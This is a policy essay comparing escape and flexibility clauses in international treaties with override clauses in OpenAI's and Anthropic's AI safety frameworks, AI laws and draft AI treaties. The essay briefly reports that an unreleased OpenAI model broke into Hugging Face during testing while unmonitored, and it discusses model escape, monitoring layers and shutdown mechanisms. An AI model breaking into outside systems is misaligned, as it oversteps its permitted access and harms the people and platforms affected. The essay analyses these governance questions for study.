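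None of these numbers alone shows a clause's effect, because governments choose the clauses they sign. If negotiators write strict exit terms into the treaties that members are most likely to want to leave, those treaties may lose many members even though the terms deter some exits. A shallow treaty with an easy exit may lose none, because it requires so little of its members. If Koremenos is right that governments design clauses carefully, this problem is worse, since treaties with different clauses will also differ in many other ways.

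A change of rules within one system gives a somewhat better test, because most of the governments stay the same. The 1994 Agreement on Safeguards reduced the penalty for using a safeguard measure by delaying retaliation for three years. Raychaudhuri notes that the number of measures then rose steeply, as Rosendorff and Milner would expect. Developing countries started most of the new cases, and India alone had begun 15 by mid-2008. But the agreement also banned voluntary export restraints, and the WTO was gaining members, so the delay in retaliation may explain only part of the rise.

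### Eight clauses compared

The table compares the eight legal cases. The entry for Schengen reflects the rules in force since 2024, and the entry for Argentina covers both of its defences.

| Case | Trigger | Notice | Reasons | Review | Compensation | Time limit | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XIX | Import surge causing or threatening serious injury | Before acting, with an exception for urgent cases | No separate duty | GATT's members, rarely and leniently | Agreed compensation or equal retaliation | As long as necessary | Equal treatment of suppliers, as most governments read it |
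| WTO safeguards | The same, after a public investigation | At each main step | Detailed published report | Panels, but appeals have stalled since 2019 | Often none for three years | Four years, eight with extensions, ten for developing countries | Equal treatment of suppliers, with exceptions |
| Human rights derogations | Emergency threatening the nation or state | Promptly | Required | Courts and expert bodies, often deferential | Damages if unlawful, usually small | None fixed | Listed rights |
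| Non-derogable rights | None; no emergency is enough | Not applicable | Not applicable | Courts, with no deference on torture | Damages for a breach | Not applicable | The right itself |
| Schengen border controls | Serious threat to public policy or internal security | Four weeks, or at once if unforeseen | Required, with a risk assessment after six months | Non-binding Commission opinions; courts | None | Two years, or three in exceptional cases | Safeguards for people facing removal |
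| Argentina's investment treaty | Threat to public order or essential security, or a grave peril | None | None until a claim | Arbitrators, after the event | Damages if the defence fails | As long as the emergency lasts | Other states' essential interests, under the necessity defence only |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events, as the party judges them | Three months | Required | No body rules on the grounds, though the Security Council may act | None | None; exit is permanent | Liability for earlier breaches |
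| Paris Agreement | None | One year, after a three-year lock-in | None | None | None | None; exit lasts until the state rejoins | Duties under customary law |

Neither of the two withdrawal clauses at the bottom of the table requires compensation, yet only one state has ever used each. Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is much riskier than its text suggests, because the state that leaves risks sanctions or an attack. Leaving the Paris Agreement has few consequences, but staying also demands little, because missing a target is not a breach. Governments use a clause with light consequences often only if they have something to gain.

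Much of the deterrent to leaving therefore comes from outside the clause. Helfer points out that few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten a financial penalty. Governments are usually deterred by damage to their reputation, the loss of members' benefits or pressure in some other area. The strength of these deterrents varies greatly between countries, as in the example of the two governments that feel the same charge differently.

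Arms treaties also differ from the rest in that they let parties leave but seldom let them suspend their obligations. Rosendorff and Milner, who observe this, suggest that governments face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Whether the effects of a suspension can be undone seems at least as important. A tariff can return to its old level after a suspension, but a state that builds a bomb during one still has the bomb and the knowledge afterwards. Leaving out a suspension clause has a drawback, because states may suspend their obligations anyway, as Iran and Ukraine both did under arms treaties that made no provision for it.

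### Strict judges and patient ones

Exporting countries won 13 of the 15 WTO cases on safeguards, but a government that lost owed no compensation for harm already done. A government could therefore invoke a safeguard on false grounds with little penalty until an exporter could retaliate. The United States lifted its steel tariffs in 2003 under the threat of European duties, but it kept its safeguard on washing machines until it expired, despite losing the case in 2022.

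Reviewers were much more lenient toward derogations and border controls. The Strasbourg institutions found only three derogations invalid, and the European Commission did not sue any government over its border controls. The results differ most in how long the measures lasted. Helfer cites a 2001 case in which the Strasbourg court upheld a detention under a derogation that Britain had filed ten years earlier, and six countries have kept border controls for over ten years. No WTO safeguard can lawfully last longer than ten years, but other barriers followed the American safeguard on solar panels and the European one on steel once they had reached their time limits.

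The investment tribunals could award heavy damages for past losses, which the WTO cannot do. But their rulings were unpredictable, because they disagreed over whether Argentina could rely on its emergency at all. A government in a crisis can weigh known damages against the benefit of acting, but it can hardly do so when arbitrators will set the amount years later on a legal theory nobody can foresee.

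The difference between trade and the other fields comes partly from who is harmed. An unlawful tariff harms foreign companies, whose governments can retaliate. Border controls and emergency detention mainly harm individuals, who can win a ruling but cannot retaliate against the state. The main exception was Britain's detention of foreign suspects, where Parliament replaced the detention power within three months of a ruling by the country's own highest court.

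### Reasons that somebody checks

A duty to give reasons seems to restrain a government when a court can later compare the measure with the government's written reasons. Judges made this comparison for France's derogation over terrorism, and a court in Bavaria did so for Germany's border controls. WTO panels examine the report that national authorities published before acting, so a government cannot make up for a poor report with better arguments before the panel.

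The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires a withdrawing state to give reasons, but it does not give any body the power to decide whether they are good enough or oblige the Security Council to respond. In 2003 the Council took no action before North Korea's withdrawal took effect.

An obligation to respond would not have been enough either. Under the Schengen rules, the Commission must eventually give an opinion on long border controls, but most of the governments that received one in June 2026 kept their controls. Reasons had more effect in the French and Bavarian cases because the judges could rule against the government, though only in one person's case.

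### Notice as a time to bargain

North Korea's notice in 1993 led to talks, and it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The American notices under the Paris Agreement led to no comparable bargain, even though the notice period was a year, compared with three months for North Korea. North Korea wanted things the United States could provide, such as fuel and reactors. The American government wanted to be free of the agreement, and the other parties had little to offer it or threaten it with.

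Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most withdrawals are attempts to obtain changes, which suggests that the North Korean pattern is common, at least in international organisations. Helfer gives an example from a treaty, the Warsaw Convention on airlines' liability to passengers. The United States gave notice that it would leave, obtained the changes it wanted and cancelled the notice before it took effect.

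A notice period that only delays an exit can still matter if the government changes before it ends. If the notice period for the first American exit from the Paris Agreement had been three months longer, Biden could have cancelled the withdrawal on taking office, and the United States would not have left that time.

### Five ways round a clause

Governments in these cases used five routes to avoid the conditions of a flexibility clause.

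| Route | What the government does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Informal deal | Settles the matter with the country most concerned, outside the clause | Export restraints on cars and steel; the EU's understanding with China on hybrid cars |
| Serial renewal | Starts a new period when the old one ends | Border controls in six Schengen countries |
| Relabelling | Describes the same conduct so that a limit no longer applies | Steel tariffs as a security measure; harsh interrogation as something less than torture |
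| Looser neighbouring clause | Uses another provision with easier conditions | Anti-dumping duties in place of safeguards; Germany's switches between Schengen procedures |
| Silence | Acts without invoking any clause | British internment in Iraq without a derogation; the American emissions inventory missing in 2025 |

The routes overlap. A government that calls an old threat "new" in order to restart a time limit is relabelling and renewing at once.

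All five routes weaken the theory's central recommendation, because a government will compare the charge for using the clause with the cost of every alternative and choose the cheapest. In the earlier example, a charge of 5 stopped false claims. If the government can get the same relief through a private deal that costs it 1, it will make the deal in normal years as well as in crises, and raising the official charge from 5 to 8 will change nothing. Negotiators seem to have understood this, since the Agreement on Safeguards both banned export restraints and made safeguards cheaper. But anti-dumping duties remained cheaper than safeguards, and governments went on using them far more.

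Rosendorff and Milner quote a defense of informal deals by the trade economists Bernard Hoekman and Michel Kostecki, who argue that export restraints nearly met GATT's compensation requirement because the exporter earned more on each unit it sold. This argument is fair for the exporter, but it leaves out the buyers.

Governments can keep renewing measures because most time limits apply to a single episode, and the government decides when a new one begins. The WTO's compulsory gap between safeguards on the same product is a better rule because it normally applies even when the government cites new grounds. The Schengen code requires no gap between periods of border control. But a government facing a compulsory gap can still turn to a different clause, as the EU did for steel, so the gap works best when the alternative clauses are about as strict.

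States can most easily relabel their conduct when a limit depends on a narrow definition. Drafters can reduce the incentive to do so by applying the same rule to conduct just outside the definition, as the European Convention does by banning inhuman treatment as absolutely as torture. Review also helps if the reviewers can check whether the label fits, as WTO panels did in 2022 with the American steel and aluminium tariffs.

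Non-compliance without notice is the hardest form of escape to prevent, because it leaves outsiders with less to examine. Some scholars whom Helfer cites regard non-compliance itself as a necessary safety valve. That is plausible for a treaty with no flexibility clause, but where there is one, a government that ignores it gets the relief without the scrutiny. So few governments derogate from human rights treaties, even though filing a notice is almost no burden, because not filing one is even less of a burden.

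The most direct remedy is to refuse the benefit of a clause to any government that has not invoked it. The European Commission of Human Rights did this to Turkey over its conduct in Cyprus, though the European Court of Human Rights was later more lenient with Britain over Iraq. Some evidence suggests that the prospect of review encourages governments to give notice. By early May 2020, 14 states had derogated from the UN's covenant on civil and political rights because of the pandemic, and Helfer notes that 12 of them had also derogated from the European or American human rights convention. Both conventions have a court, while the covenant has only a committee whose views governments can ignore.

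## Override clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have also written flexibility clauses into their safety frameworks, which no other party has signed. A safety framework sets out a company's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding which protections, or mitigations, its models need. It usually lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company promises to strengthen its mitigations before it releases a model that crosses a threshold, and sometimes before it develops the model further. Mitigations include filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of users, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An override clause lets the company relax or set aside a requirement, usually because a competitor has been less careful.

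### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs mitigations that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

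Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, "Marginal risk", lets the company lower its requirements if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable mitigations. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast or a rumour is not enough. But the framework doesn't explain what counts as confirmation, and outsiders often know little about another company's mitigations.

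OpenAI must also conclude that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI makes this judgment itself, and the framework does not define "meaningfully".

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The framework sets no deadline, but the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), suggests that the acknowledgement would come before the change.

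Finally, OpenAI must stay "more protective" than the other developer and share information to validate that claim, though the clause doesn't specify with whom. If the other developer has almost no mitigations, OpenAI could meet this condition with very weak ones, and only the condition on overall risk would require stronger ones.

The clause applies only to the capability area in which the competitor was careless, so a competitor's weak protection against biological misuse would not let OpenAI relax its rules on cyberattacks. But the clause has no time limit, and it doesn't require OpenAI to restore its mitigations if the competitor improves.

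An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The framework allows this person to decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. Under a less conspicuous passage in section 4.2, which may matter as much, the advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary mitigations are sufficient. A competitor's carelessness can therefore make weaker mitigations look sufficient without OpenAI invoking section 4.3, and the duty to acknowledge an adjustment would then not apply. Governments chose anti-dumping duties over safeguard measures for a similar reason, to avoid the conditions attached to safeguards.

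### A rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to two events. First, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Second, the company found that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

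OpenAI was still applying the existing framework two weeks later. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, announced stronger mitigations and linked to the 2025 framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current protections in November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 override clause is probably still in force.

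### Anthropic's promise becomes conditional

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. A footnote contained an override clause much like OpenAI's. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent mitigations and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

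Anthropic (2026) dropped the unilateral commitment in Version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It describes the old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, which leaves out the footnote.

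Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, appears to be the one now in force. Its Appendix A contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The two that can require delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
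|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead with a highly capable model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
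| A competitor has a better mitigation | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to build a highly capable model, and one of the rivals has poor mitigations. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither condition for delay is met. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since version 3.1 the policy has explicitly allowed this, but outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a pause that is optional.

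The two companies also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI needs evidence about a competitor before it may relax a requirement, so the requirement stands if that evidence is missing. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough. GATT's working party likewise gave the United States the benefit of the doubt in the dispute over women's hats, and this did much to decide the case.

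Anthropic's policy is stricter than OpenAI's about explaining such decisions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must compare its mitigations with theirs in a published risk report. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it on their own.

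### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its previous pace, plausibly in large part because of automation.

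In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined an unredacted version and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

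On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said it was still evaluating the implications. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic thinks it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model for the purposes of Appendix A. Even if it does think so, it would be bound to delay only if it also had the required evidence about its competitors.

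The announcement came in an amended prospectus for investors, and Zinner found no separate statement on Anthropic's website. Anthropic may therefore have made the decision public more because of its investors than because of the framework. The episode also shows how outside review can help. METR could test Anthropic's estimate of past acceleration against internal data, but readers cannot do the same for the forecasts that Anthropic has kept confidential.

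### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends its conditional promises as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to improve its mitigations while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe.

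This argument has force. Keeping a promise to stop alone could put a company out of business, and the theory of escape clauses predicts that a party will break a promise when keeping it would hurt the party more than the agreement helps it. It may be better for a company to admit in advance that it would not stop than to make a promise it would later abandon. Anthropic also concedes that the best solution would probably be for third parties to govern all leading developers.

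But the policy states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". A government that derogates from a human rights treaty has to point to an actual or imminent emergency. Anthropic gave up its general commitment because an emergency looked likely, when it could have kept the commitment and strengthened the footnote on emergencies.

The argument also depends on how much one company's conduct influences the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract staff and customers, pushing its rivals to copy them. He calls these effects "very strong". If he is right, a company that lowers its mitigations probably leads others to do the same, increasing the risk to the public by more than its own contribution. Amodei could reply that good practices spread only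 while the company setting the example is competitive. He thinks that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Anthropic has since unilaterally adopted one small restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he had earlier compared the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather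 than slow down a little.

Other critics point to Anthropic's commercial interests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the prospectus as an admission that Anthropic will slow down substantially only if the whole industry does, while its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. A company with that plan has a reason to find the collective-action argument convincing. The argument may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the company alone decide when it applies.

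### When matching a rival adds to the risk

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Britain, has compared the override clauses of six companies. It argues that a company that weakens its safeguards to match a less careful rival can raise the total risk, even though the rival's model has already made the world more dangerous.

Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and each model refuses 95 per cent of people who want help with an attack. Each attacker tries all three models and needs only one to fail. If the models fail independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, so about 14 per cent of attackers get help. Company A then weakens its mitigations, and the others respond.

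| Stage | A turns away | B turns away | C turns away | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 95% | 95% | 95% | 14% |
| A weakens | 50% | 95% | 95% | 55% |
| B follows | 50% | 60% | 95% | 72% |
| C follows | 50% | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| A recovers | 95% | 60% | 60% | 66% |

When B and C lower their mitigations, both stay more protective than A, as OpenAI's clause would require, but their changes raise the share of attackers who get help from 55 to 82 per cent. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, since a rise from 55 to 72 per cent is clearly meaningful. But a company under commercial pressure would have to estimate its own effect on overall risk, with poor data on its rivals. In the last row, A has restored its mitigations, but most attackers still get help because B and C were not required to restore theirs.

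The relative-risk argument works perfectly if A turns nobody away, because every attacker would then get help from A and nothing B or C did would change the total. It also works better if failures are not independent, because an attacker skilled enough to get past B would probably have got past A anyway. Both points assume that A's model is as capable as the others and as easy to obtain.

The argument is much weaker for accidents than for misuse. An attacker who can use A's model may not need B's, but a model escaping from A's computers doesn't make B's models any less likely to escape, so the risks add up. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident of this kind, and another developer's carelessness would have been no reason for OpenAI to monitor its own models less. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers mitigations against both accidents and misuse.

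### Changing the rules instead

A company that finds its override clause inconvenient can amend the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the changes. The public may therefore get no warning, whereas a state leaving the Paris Agreement must give a year's notice.

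Anthropic has used this power often, issuing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months of 2026. Many of the changes were minor or made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

Others loosened a requirement just before it first applied or after they had missed it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. It explained the change by saying that stolen weights were not the main danger at that level of capability. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it had extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic (2026)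 disclosed the lapse and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed and less reliable tests. Both explanations are plausible, but only Anthropic assessed them.

Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, a few months before announcing that it had met the threshold. In April it specified that AI must double the pace of progress, not just researchers' productivity, which is a harder test. In July it ruled out cases in which AI offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It described the April change as a clarification and said the threshold had been difficult to define.

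OpenAI's advisory group recommends amendments to the framework and the chief executive decides on them, as with any other decision under the framework. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but sets no rule on when it must publish a change.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

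The act turns a voluntary promise into one that a public authority can enforce, and adds a duty to give reasons for changing it. But it sets no minimum level of mitigations, so a company can lower its own if it publishes an explanation. The 30 days are also more generous than Anthropic's own rule. The penalty is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reports has $131 billion on hand.

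New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must record how and why they have changed their safety framework. They must also give the European Commission's AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. The office can then judge the new version against the code's requirement that frameworks be at least "state-of-the-art". The Commission can fine companies that breach the act itself up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever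 is higher.

These rules may not apply to the override clauses. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address California's SB 53 and the EU code. It describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If the legal duties apply only to those documents, a company could change its better-known framework without having to justify the change. A court or regulator might decide that the duties also cover the better-known frameworks, since both companies present them as their main statements on severe risks.

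### The seven features

| Feature | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival's dangerous system without comparable mitigations, rigorously confirmed | None needed to go ahead; the promises to delay have triggers instead |
| Notice | Public acknowledgement, with no deadline | Risk reports every three to six months |
| Reasons | Information showing that it is still more protective than the rival | Comparison with competitors and an account of benefits, if it relies on relative risk |
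| Review | Internal; the board may reverse a decision | Board and trust approve if relative risk plays a major role; outside review of some reports, not binding |
| Compensation | None | None |
| Time limit | None | None |
| Floor | More protective than the rival | Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it plans to maintain or improve |

OpenAI's clause has the better trigger, and Anthropic's policy has stronger rules on giving reasons and on review. Anthropic's minimum standard is also firmer as written, because it doesn't drop when a competitor's mitigations get weaker. Neither company has to pay anything when it relaxes a requirement or restore it after a fixed period.

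An AI company makes its promise to the public, which has no comparable way to retaliate as a treaty partner can. When the United States imposed unlawful steel tariffs, the European Community could threaten duties on American exports, and the tariffs ended. If an AI company lowers its mitigations, other AI companies could respond by lowering theirs, but that would harm the public further. Employees can resign and customers can go elsewhere, and Amodei thinks such pressures are effective. However, they depend on people noticing the change and caring about it more than about pay or the quality of the product.

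A state also cannot rewrite a treaty by itself. Even when the Schengen governments loosened the limits on their own border controls, they needed a majority of member states and the agreement of the European Parliament. OpenAI's chief executive can amend its framework through the same procedure used to invoke the override clause, though the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, amending the policy is easier than using its override clause. The board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead that rests largely on relative risk, but the board can change that rule after only consulting the trust.

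## Exit terms in international AI agreements

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, lets a party leave at any time without giving a reason. Governments and companies signed two further documents in autumn 2026, but neither is binding, so a signatory can abandon them whenever it likes. The strictest exit terms are in a draft treaty that no government has adopted. Under that draft, a state would have to give up its large AI data centres before leaving.

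### One treaty and two pledges

The Framework Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. Its parties must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

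Article 3 contains two large exceptions. The treaty does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The wording lacks a phrase such as "which it considers", so on Schill and Briese's approach the security exception is not self-judging. But the treaty gives no court the power to review how parties use the exception, and leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means.

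Under Article 35, a withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice was received. If a party's notice arrived on 5 December, the party would leave on 1 April. The article requires no triggering event, minimum membership period or compensation. These terms are looser than those of the Paris Agreement, but they probably matter little. A government that wanted to build military AI without restrictions would have no reason to leave, because the agreement's exceptions already cover military AI.

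The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has no terms on notice, duration or withdrawal. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six governments and ten companies, and reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build mechanisms to shut down models they control.

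A signatory of the Paris Call would seldom need to leave, because the promises are already flexible. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the commitment requires nothing in a country without such standards.

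On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not an international agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Neither account mentions an end date or a procedure for leaving.

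The accord also refers to possible future laws or regulations. If Congress wrote its terms into law, the companies could no longer withdraw from them. Amodei proposed legislation of this kind in November. It would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development more generally. Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise its steps over time. Until it does, it can reverse them at will.

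Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. If both countries limited the pace of AI development, each would need to know how quickly the other could lift its limits. A law binding AI companies would leave that question open between the two countries.

### Leaving the superintelligence treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that artificial superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. It has published two versions of an agreement to prevent this. One, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the United States and China more control.

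Both versions limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of their estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Both versions also require monitoring of any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Article XV, on withdrawal, is almost identical in the two versions. A party may withdraw if it judges that the "extraordinary events" test of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is met. It must give twelve months' notice to the body that runs the agreement and, during those months, cooperate with efforts to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes handing over or permanently disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

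A state that has left also remains exposed to "protective actions" under Article XII. If credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence, treaty members may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A departing state is therefore nearly as constrained as a member. It escapes inspections and the restrictions on research, but it loses its chips and still cannot safely try to build superintelligence, the main thing the treaty forbids.

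MIRI's team describes its members as "not well-versed in international law" and found no clear precedent for making a state dismantle equipment before leaving a treaty. It also concedes that effective barriers to withdrawal are difficult to create, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

The team mentions stronger barriers to withdrawal that it left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. Chips could have locks that stop them working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

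The draft has some gaps that its annotations do not discuss. First, withdrawal does not depend on certification. A departing state must cooperate in dismantling its clusters, but nothing in Article XV delays its withdrawal if it does not. If it refuses, it would be outside the treaty after twelve months with its chips intact. It would still be responsible for the breach, but the other parties could do little about that except impose sanctions or use force.

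The MIRI draft also lets a state withdraw by announcing that it is leaving, without giving reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI's team cites as a precedent for the draft's wording, requires a departing state to explain the extraordinary events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The omission looks like an oversight, because a statement of reasons would give the other members something to negotiate over during the notice year.

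The threat of force after withdrawal has a weak legal basis. The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments reject pre-emptive self-defence. Members promise not to treat protective actions as provocations, but that promise does not bind a state that has left. A strike on a nuclear-armed former member could start a war that the treaty's supporters would also want to avoid.

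### An emergency power to tighten the rules

The MIRI draft has an emergency clause that, unlike a derogation, mainly tightens members' obligations. If inaction would create a security risk, the director-general of the body that runs the agreement may immediately change the computation limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the agreement's executive council approves it.

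How easily such a change can survive depends on who sits on the council. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. The council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decides by majority. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block the change.

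The thirty-day limit makes it harder for an emergency measure to become permanent, since the measure ends if the council does nothing. But the clause does not stop the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31, which is how several Schengen governments kept their border controls in place. It also does not explicitly restrict the director-general to tightening the rules. After a large cyberattack, for example, a director-general might argue that members needed to train a more powerful model to defend themselves.

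How much members need a right to withdraw also depends on who can amend the agreement. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China can amend the whole agreement for every member if the two of them agree. A country such as South Korea might accept one set of limits and later face much stricter ones. Its only protection would be to withdraw, and it would then lose the equipment it uses to make advanced chips. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology as advanced, including the processors in ordinary phones.

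### A treaty without an exit clause

*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a group of democracies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together through a body modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would ban very large training runs outside the project unless it approved them.

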